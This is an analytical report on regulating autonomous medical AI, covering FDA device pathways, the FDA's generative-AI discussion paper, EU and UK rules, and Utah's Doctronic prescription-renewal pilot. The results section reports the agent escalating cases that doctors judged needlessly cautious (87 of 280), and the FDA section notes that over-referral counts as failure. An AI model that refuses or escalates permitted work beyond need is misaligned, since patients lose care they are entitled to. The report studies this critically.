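Some doctors think that requiring a doctor's approval will eventually be a mistake. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that, in five cognitive tasks, AI alone may soon provide better care than either doctors alone or doctors who control an AI system. They expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors' judgement rather than replace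 it. Most clinicians who prescribe seem to agree. In the survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto*, only 23.5% supported letting AI refill prescriptions without sign-off, even for low-risk drugs and patients without complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk drugs.

The case for removing the doctor relies heavily on tests that favour the AI. Medical Economics describes one in which a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Benchmarks also give the AI a written description of the patient, so someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

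In the Kano study, senior doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients thought that AI feedback had clearly improved the plans, but the doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The senior doctors may have been better at judging long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, but the doctors on site knew things about their patients that were not in the notes. An agent that looks better than a doctor when judged from notes might therefore lose much of its advantage in the clinic.

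A second AI system could do some of the reviewing. Wu and colleagues found that answers reviewed by another company's model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than answers a model reviewed itself. The result depended on a strong model making the final revision, and some combinations of models did worse than the best model alone.

For renewals, a hospital could make better use of its doctors by giving them fewer cases and more information. It could send them patients with missing tests, changed symptoms or several interacting drugs, and let them order a test or call the patient. The doctors would then have a reason to look closely and a way to get information the agent did not have. The agent or other software choosing these cases may miss patients who need review, so someone should still check a random sample of the rest.

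### Approving an agent's contracts

Approving an agent's contracts also takes time and money, but a company can compare that expense with its losses in dollars, which a hospital can't easily do with kidney damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manufacturer's purchasing agent accepts bad terms in 1% of orders and that a bad order loses its full value. A buyer who reviews every order catches half of the bad ones, and each review costs $10 of her time. On a $10,000 order, review reduces the expected loss from $100 to $50. On a $200 order, it saves an average of only $1. Review breaks even at $2,000, so the manufacturer has a reason to let the agent act alone on smaller orders.

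Omissions are also a problem when an agent summarizes a contract for approval. If the summary gives the price, quantity and delivery date but leaves out the automatic renewal, the buyer will approve a bad contract that looks fine. Requiring the summary to list the total cost, contract length and how to cancel would help, as long as ordinary software checks that none is missing.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that an agent's mistake may also carry over into its later steps. An agent might misread a stock report and conclude that the factory needs 10,000 boxes a month instead of 1,000. It then chooses a supplier that can deliver 10,000, negotiates a bulk discount and books warehouse space. By the time the buyer sees the order, everything in it matches the wrong number. She would be more likely to catch the error if the agent asked her to confirm the quantity before it contacted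 any suppliers.

The manufacturer can also test the buyer with planted bad orders, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks. Some of these orders should leave out terms, since omissions are the hardest errors to notice. If the buyer fails to catch most of the planted orders, the manufacturer should lower the agent's spending cap or give her more time. A hospital can run the same test with fictional patients, as long as it stops the prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy.

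## What must be shown today before a medical machine may act alone?

Some machines already diagnose or treat patients without a clinician approving each act. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a deadly rhythm. An automated external defibrillator (AED) determines whether a collapsed person needs a shock, and a bystander usually only presses the button. Closed-loop insulin systems adjust a pump every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. Eye-screening software analyzes photographs of the retina and determines whether a patient with diabetes should see a specialist, without an eye doctor looking at the pictures.

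Each of these machines does one narrow task, using a signal it measures directly. For defibrillators, waiting for a doctor would also be more dangerous than letting the machine act, because a person in cardiac arrest can die within minutes. But a renewal agent depends on what the patient tells it, and most patients could safely wait a day for a doctor.

### The evidence behind eye screening and insulin pumps

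In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed it, published the trial with colleagues that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse results for 819. The software identified 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 90%. Both figures exceeded the trial plan's targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

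So the software missed about one diseased patient in eight. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target. A renewal agent that missed one dangerous renewal in eight would be alarming, but a miss does less harm in eye screening. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, the patient should be tested again in a year, and many people with diabetes don't get screened at all. The trial compared the software's results with grades from a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images than the software received. This is a better standard than agreement with ordinary doctors, because repeating a doctor's mistake would not count as a correct result.

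The FDA has since cleared at least two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024, it cleared a version of AEYE-DS that works with a handheld camera.

The FDA first put closed-loop insulin systems through its most demanding review, then moved to lighter ones. It approved the first system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016 after 123 people with type 1 diabetes used it for three months without a severe episode of low blood sugar. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe episodes could still be as high as 2.4% of patients every three months. The FDA later created a lower-risk category for dosing software that works with separately reviewed pumps and sensors. In 2024, it extended the use of one such product, Insulet's SmartAdjust, to adults with type 2 diabetes, after a 13-week study in which about 300 adults used it and their glucose control improved.

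### Three ways to get a device past the FDA

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a medical product before a company may sell it. The FDA puts devices into three risk classes, and most devices that need review take one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device has the same intended use, and any new technology leaves it as safe and effective as the old device | EyeArt |
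| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | IDx-DR |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high, for instance because the device sustains life | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Implanted defibrillators |

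De Novo and premarket approval both require the FDA to decide whether a device is safe enough for its benefits. A 510(k) asks for a comparison, which is informative only if somebody has good evidence about the older device. That device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. (The difference also matters when injured patients sue.)

The history of automated external defibrillators (AEDs) is a good argument against relying on comparison with existing devices for life-critical machines. For years the FDA classed AEDs as high-risk but cleared new ones through 510(k)s, which rely on such comparisons. Between 2005 and 2014, it received about 72,000 reports of failures, and manufacturers carried out 111 recalls affecting more than two million units. Many of the problems came from design and manufacturing, such as poor control over purchased components. In 2015, the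 FDA ordered manufacturers to seek premarket approval, which includes an examination of how they make the device.

### How a language model got into an insulin app

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the company says it is the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model. A doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The language model handles the conversation with the patient, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

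UpDoc went through the FDA's 510(k) process. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares it with d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system, and finds that the two have the same intended use. UpDoc falls under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function. The summary marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes.

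Skipping a clinical trial is defensible for the dose calculation, since the doctor sets the rule and the algorithm only applies it. The conversation with the patient is new, but the FDA's comparison with d-Nav doesn't list it as a difference. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is 115 and the app records 150. Even an algorithm that works perfectly could then recommend too much insulin. The FDA may have seen tests of such errors in the software documents, but its public summary gives no error rate for them.

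MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. That conflicts with the accounts of UpDoc, unless only the dose calculation counts as the regulated part.

A renewal agent couldn't easily take the same regulatory route as UpDoc. Its developer would need to find an existing device that decides whether any of 192 drugs still suits a patient, and no doctor writes a formula for that decision in advance. If the FDA treated the agent as a device, the developer would probably need a De Novo authorisation, or premarket approval if the FDA considered the risk high.

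### Approving changes in advance

An update can invalidate the evidence for an AI system, as Zhao and colleagues calculated for cars. American law partly solves this by letting a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as the FDA confirmed in its clearance letter to UpDoc. A major change to the device's intended use still requires a new submission.

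UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new insulin products, new languages and new ways to enter data. Every change must pass all the automated tests, and clinical experts must review it. Readings imported from another source must exactly match manually entered values. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

These conditions are strict, but some of the permitted changes directly affect safety. The company may update the highest dose a doctor can configure and redefine which symptoms count as low blood sugar. It could therefore loosen one of its own fixed limits without another FDA review. It may also add features for calculating mealtime doses. The plan forbids changes to "core clinical decision-making", but the company has to decide which changes those are.

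Such plans suit ordinary software because engineers can describe a change before they make it. A company that replaces one language model with another can't list in advance everything the new model will do differently. The company may not even choose when the model changes, because the model's developer can update it. The FDA is asking manufacturers how they could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A contract that lets the company keep the old version until it has tested the new one would be a sensible minimum for an agent that acts alone.

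### Software that escapes device review

Some medical software never goes through premarket review because the law doesn't count it as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support tools for health professionals. The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. As Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text, a tool must meet four conditions:

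1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

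The revision relaxed the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, as long as only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may suggest a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is still a device. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider the level of automation and the time pressure on the clinician when it judges whether she can really review the basis for a recommendation.

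The day after the first version came out, the FDA withdrew a separate guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Developers now have more freedom to stay outside device review, and those still subject to it have less official advice about what evidence to collect.

An agent that renews prescriptions by itself can't use this exclusion, because it makes the decision and a patient uses it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that existing device policies still cover software for patients and caregivers. If the same agent instead drafted each renewal, showed the doctor its reasons and waited for her signature, it could meet all four conditions and need no premarket review. The conditions concern what the company intends the doctor to do, but the studies of automation bias found that doctors may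 not do it. A company could therefore avoid premarket review by adding an approval step that catches few errors.

### Is an AI prescriber a device or a practitioner?

The FDA regulates products, while the states decide who may practise medicine. Federal law forbids the FDA to interfere with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on her patient. An AI agent that prescribes is a product that a company offers for treating disease, but it also performs an act that state law reserves for licensed people.

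Even with FDA clearance, therefore, an agent could not prescribe where state law requires a human to do it. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, expects state rules on medical practice to help keep clinical AI in a supporting role. State permission also doesn't settle whether the agent is a medical device, and lawyers disagree about whether the FDA should oversee Utah's system.

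H.R. 238, a bill by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would connect the two systems by letting AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reported that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025, and that Schweikert's 2023 version never left committee. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

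The bill doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe or whether a doctor must review the prescriptions. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called the idea premature because it seems to cover both very high-risk and very low-risk drugs. The bill also accepts 510(k) clearance, so once the FDA had authorised one prescribing agent, a competitor could qualify by showing that its agent was equivalent, much as AED manufacturers once did.

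### What the FDA is considering for generative AI and agents

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no rules. The agency says on its web page for the paper that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

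The paper would rate each function on two scales, much like the risk tiers that combine autonomy with consequence. One scale measures the harm from relying on a wrong output. The other measures autonomy, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists its four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. At full autonomy, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than starting treatment for a stroke. Patient-facing tools may need tighter controls because patients are less able to spot mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

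A renewal agent without prior review would rank as fully autonomous, but its position on the other scale would vary by drug. Renewing an allergy tablet for the wrong patient is rarely serious, while renewing lisinopril for the woman with failing kidneys could kill her. Regulators could therefore require much more evidence for some of the 192 drugs than for others. The paper doesn't specify these requirements, and Covington points out that it also doesn't match positions on the scales to the three existing device classes.

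The FDA accepts that it can't rely on testing a representative sample of the inputs a generative AI device might receive. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's explanation that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA proposes to examine these devices roughly as medicine examines doctors, who also qualify without having faced every possible case.

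Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the two stages. In the first, testers would run the finished product, as the company plans to deploy it, on large sets of artificial or recorded cases. They could assess ten groups of skills, including recognising emergencies, adjusting doses for weak kidneys, admitting uncertainty and, for agents, stopping for a human before an irreversible action. Sending everyone to the emergency room would also count as a failure, so an agent could not look safe by refusing too much.

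The second stage would confirm the results in conditions closer to clinical practice. The least demanding method uses past patients' records. Other methods are to run the device silently alongside normal care, test it on actors who play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. The most demanding is a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment. The FDA suggests that some devices might not need a prospective study.

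A renewal agent would be a poor candidate for that exemption, because running it silently alongside doctors wouldn't reveal dangers that the doctors also miss.

The most consequential question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. The Innolitics article, whose author advises companies on FDA submissions, strongly favours this. It argues that a trial before launch tests one version of a product at one time and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring continues as the product and its patients change. This is a good reason to require monitoring, but a weaker reason to require less evidence before launch. As with staged release, the first patients would bear more of the risk, and slow kidney damage might go unnoticed. Accepting less evidence makes more sense for strep throat, where a wrong prescription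 usually shows within days.

The FDA asks whether AI agents should get more evaluation or oversight when they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave humans fewer chances to review the work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency doesn't propose separate rules for agents.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the autumn. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA not to regulate software that isn't legally a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products.

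In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, protecting patients while supporting responsible innovation. In June, its members had adopted a firmer principle, that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. Taken literally, that principle would rule out the FDA's fully autonomous category. The AMA doesn't seem to apply it so strictly, since its billing codes have included one for autonomous eye screening since 2021.

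### Two sets of rules in the European Union

In the EU, an AI system that treats patients must satisfy medical device law now and the AI Act later. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software in class III, the highest risk class, if it informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm. Closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators are also in class III because they diagnose as well as treat. Before selling a class III device, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation designated by a government to assess products. The British company Skin Analytics obtained one in 2025 for DERM, software that can rule out skin cancer without a dermatologist.

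The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and must support its claims with a clinical evaluation. It can sometimes rely on data from another company's equivalent device, but for a class III device it generally needs a contract that gives it continuing access to the other company's technical file. This requirement is stricter than a 510(k), where a manufacturer can compare its product with a competitor's without the competitor's cooperation.

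The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 14 requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve each action. As with the American change plans, a provider can make a change without a new assessment if it described that change in the first one.

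Most of these duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus were in force. They postpone the high-risk duties to two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and emergency triage of patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
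| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* names medical devices among the products with the later deadline. The delay doesn't change medical device law, so an autonomous treatment system still needs its certificate. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI wasn't postponed either.

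Even with both sets of approvals, a European company would struggle to copy Utah's pilot. EU medicines law defines prescriptions as those issued by "a professional person qualified to do so", which seems to rule out software.

### The British approach

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still works from 2002 regulations, which follow older EU rules. Under them, much medical software falls into the lowest risk class, and its manufacturer can declare its own compliance. The MHRA plans to move riskier software into higher classes, where an outside body would check it. The agency also accepts many devices with EU certificates.

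While it prepares new rules, the MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a programme begun in 2024 in which companies and regulators work out what evidence a new kind of AI device should need. Taking part doesn't permit a company to sell its product, whereas Utah's agreement let Doctronic serve real patients from the start. In 2025, the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on the regulation of AI in healthcare.

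### Which guarantees regulators demand

Of the five kinds of guarantee, these regimes come closest to requiring a safety case. An application for premarket approval or an EU certificate combines a stated use, evidence and an argument that the benefits outweigh the risks, and somebody outside the company can refuse it. The FDA recommends a formal safety case for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream. UpDoc's 510(k) was a much thinner version of a safety case, because most of its argument was that an existing product does the same job.

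Regulators often want failure rates too, but only for particular tasks. The IDx-DR trial measured how often the software missed disease, with a confidence interval. Neither the FDA nor the EU sets a maximum rate of serious harm for autonomous medical AI in general, and the trial's 819 participants were too few to establish a rate as low as one in 10,000. When regulators accept that much uncertainty, they rely on the task being narrow and on monitoring after sale.

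Fixed limits are required case by case. UpDoc has to keep its dosing logic deterministic, but no general rule requires developers of medical agents to put ordinary software between a language model and a prescription. None of the regimes discussed here requires a formal proof either, although a regulator could now reasonably ask for one when the dosing function is short.

Only the EU makes financial cover a condition of selling a medical device, through its Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to have enough to meet their potential liability. In the US, the FDA can approve a device without asking whether its maker could compensate anyone it harms.

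## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

UpDoc and IDx-DR went to the FDA before they reached patients. Doctronic instead asked Utah to suspend the rules that stop software from prescribing. Utah did so through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that suspends named rules for one company during a supervised trial of an AI system. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare, a doctor was still approving every renewal in August 2026. The published results therefore contain no evidence about what happens when Doctronic's agent prescribes alone.

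### What Utah suspended and what it kept

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for letting its AI authorise renewals. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules. For example, the AI doesn't have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision, but a hospital that later treats the patient for kidney damage may find no record of the renewal.

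The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's statement, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Patients can still sue, but a doctor who doesn't risk her licence by relying on the agent has less reason to check it.

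Federal law, privacy law and patients' legal remedies stay in force. The agent may only renew drugs on a list that excludes injectable and controlled drugs, and it may not start or change a treatment. If the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

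Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, what users complained about, and a random sample of cases. It must also report injuries, but only those "of which Participant becomes aware". A company that doesn't follow up with patients could comply and still miss most injuries that develop slowly.

Either side could end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the Office had the power to stop the trial. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. In its FAQ, the Office writes that any continuation needs a new decision, and it doesn't mention having made one. Unless the agreement was extended, Doctronic lost its protection in October and owed the state a final report by late November, including any injuries and lawsuits.

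### How the agent gains more freedom

The signed agreement has three phases. In the first, doctors review every decision for 250 patients before the prescription goes out. In the second, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. In the third, they review a sample of decisions each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and analyse the whole system once a year.

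The state has since tightened the first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is a clear improvement, because under the old rule the agent could have started renewing blood thinners by itself even if hardly any of the first 250 patients took one. The original list had nine classes of drugs, and only five of its 192 drugs were blood thinners. If the new groups match the nine classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the agent can renew the whole list alone.

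The groups are still broad. Lisinopril is grouped with cholesterol drugs such as atorvastatin, so 250 good cardiovascular renewals could include very few for lisinopril, and perhaps none for a patient with failing kidneys.

Sources differ on how closely doctors will check the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company will sample 10% of cases, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives a similar figure, but the signed agreement requires review of every case. Suppose two of the 1,000 renewals are dangerous. Doctors who review all 1,000 could notice both, while a 10% sample would include neither about 81% of the time.

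The Office must approve each move to the second phase. It writes that clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a specified rate of agreement with doctors first. Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't specify a rate, so the Office has to judge what rate is high enough.

### The results so far

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The table combines percentages from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and applies them to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

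| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Agent recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor approved | 43 |
| Agent recommended renewal, and neither doctor approved on the information available | 22 |
| Agent sent the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should | 193 |
| Agent sent the case to a doctor, who thought it was too cautious | 87 |

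Reviewing doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew. That is well below the 99.2% agreement in urgent-care visits, but it comes from prescription renewals, the task the agent performs.

Doctors who disagreed wanted more information, such as laboratory results. This is somewhat encouraging, because it means some reviewers notice when a test is missing. But the second doctor usually overruled them. The state treats this as ordinary disagreement between doctors, which it may well be. If the drug was lisinopril, however, the doctor who asked for a kidney test may have been right, and nobody can tell from a vote between two doctors who both lack the result.

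The state also reports that at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure favors the agent because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 cases that the first approved.

Doctors considered 87 of the agent's 280 escalations (31%) too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The Office had already written in its May data sheet that caution is welcome in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. The Office is right to wait, because an agent tuned to approve more renewals might also approve some of the 193 it was right to escalate, and doctors would have to test the new version.

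The fullest public statement about harm is in an older status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from about three months into the trial. The Office wrote that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its agent and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Members of the public had sent customer-support questions, but none about safety. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

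This is reassuring about frequent or obvious harm but is much weaker evidence about rare harm, partly because neither news account of the five-month results gives the number of requests. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without the number, people outside the trial can't calculate a confidence bound, and even a count of how often reviewers agreed with the AI wouldn't put a bound on injuries. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors.

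The Office had no robust evidence of benefits either. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and measure effects on health and costs later. Users mentioned the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages, and some pharmacists found the system convenient. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, says repeat use is "off the charts" and that difficulty getting prescriptions causes about 30% of missed medication. Repeat use suggests patients like the service, but the state would need pharmacy records to tell whether they now miss fewer doses.

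### The doctors' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the 20 April letter that asked the state to suspend the trial. Their best argument is that a refill request gives a doctor a reason to ask whether a treatment still works. Without that check, a patient who suffers no sudden injury may still spend months or years on an outdated or poorly suited drug. Reviewers would not record this as an error if each renewal looked reasonable by itself.

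The Board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the agent was in use. Perrone (2026), in the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, found that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and none was a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their changes. The Department refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still approving every renewal and the Office could cancel the trial at any time. Those are good reasons not to halt the trial immediately, but they don't address the Board's argument about slow harm, because a doctor who approves refills from a screen may not ask whether the treatment still works.

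The letter did change how the state reviews new trials. The Board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will also have to vet future applicants.

In a June letter, the American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physicians' oversight. It also wanted any clinical use of AI to follow established standards of medical practice. The state says the trial meets the standard of care while a doctor reviews every renewal, so the letter matters most for the later phases.

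The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the trial most carefully in the May memorandum on health records. The Office compared the agent with ordinary refill practice and also argued that the trial's data are valuable in themselves. It conceded that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", and concluded that a limited risk was worth taking to find out. Medical experiments are usually justified this way, and the argument is reasonable while doctors approve each prescription. It is harder to accept in the later phases, when patients would bear more risk and the state might still not be measuring whether they were injured.

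The memorandum also proposed stricter rules for several drugs:

- Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, should come off the list.
- Before renewing certain blood thinners, the agent should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the case to a doctor. Patients should also have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor at about day 90.
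- The agent should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that.

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets. The slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* also list clearer procedures for certain drugs, better use of health records and new liability terms, so the Office seems to have adopted at least part of the rest.

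TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned about "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Mello also found the contract unclear about the company's accountability when errors injure patients. The state has since put her on its healthcare AI advisory group.

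### Did Utah bypass the FDA?

Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the agent meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Bressman wrote in April that Doctronic said it hadn't communicated with the FDA. Utah and Doctronic respond that states regulate the practice of medicine, which includes prescribing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements change only state rules, not the FDA's authority. Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. Utah therefore let the trial begin without a decision on whether Doctronic needed that permission.

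Bressman's criticism is reasonable even if Utah is right about the law. The normal safeguard is a licence if prescribing is the practice of medicine, or premarket review if the agent is a device. A licence requires years of training and examinations, and the agreement suspended the licence requirement for the agent. Utah's only substitute for either safeguard was the Office's own review of the company's proposal. Bressman would prefer a national licensing system for such AI.

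He also objects that companies set their own benchmarks and then persuade regulators to accept them. The Office replies that applicants may only propose benchmarks, which it and the relevant regulator must approve. Both descriptions fit Doctronic, since the company proposed the safety protocol in its contract and the state signed the contract.

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could still change its mind.

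### Utah's other medical agreements

By autumn 2026, Utah had approved several more trials, and officials had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that three new trials could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review.

| Company | What the AI may do | First stage of review | Status |
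|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Doctor still approving every renewal in August 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | 250 requests, with more than 98% agreement | Approved by April 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne that isn't severe and prescribe creams or gels | 100 patients | Trial runs until 5 October 2027 |
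| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Doctor reviews each renewal | Not yet begun in early October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women | Human oversight at launch | Not yet begun in early October 2026 |

Legion's agreement is narrower than Doctronic's. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI may renew drugs such as common antidepressants but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". That could be far too slow for a suicidal patient on a Friday evening, unless the service also directs them to emergency help.

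Legion also has pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. The first stage requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and the next requires more than 99% on 1,000, which allows at most nine. Either of the Doctronic agent's scores, 91% or 97%, would have failed the first test. This doesn't mean Legion's AI is safer, since it handles fewer kinds of drug and may have easier cases. But it is odd that Doctronic's trial, which is broader and riskier, has the vaguer standard.

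Nolla's trial goes further because its AI starts treatments. Adults in Utah send photos of their faces and answer questions, and the AI chooses from a set of approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

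The Utah Office describes a somewhat different scheme for such trials. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription, and the AI can advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to refuse or escalate. Severe injuries must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then resume reviewing every prescription in advance. Doctronic's signed agreement does not include this automatic return to full review, which would be at least as useful there.

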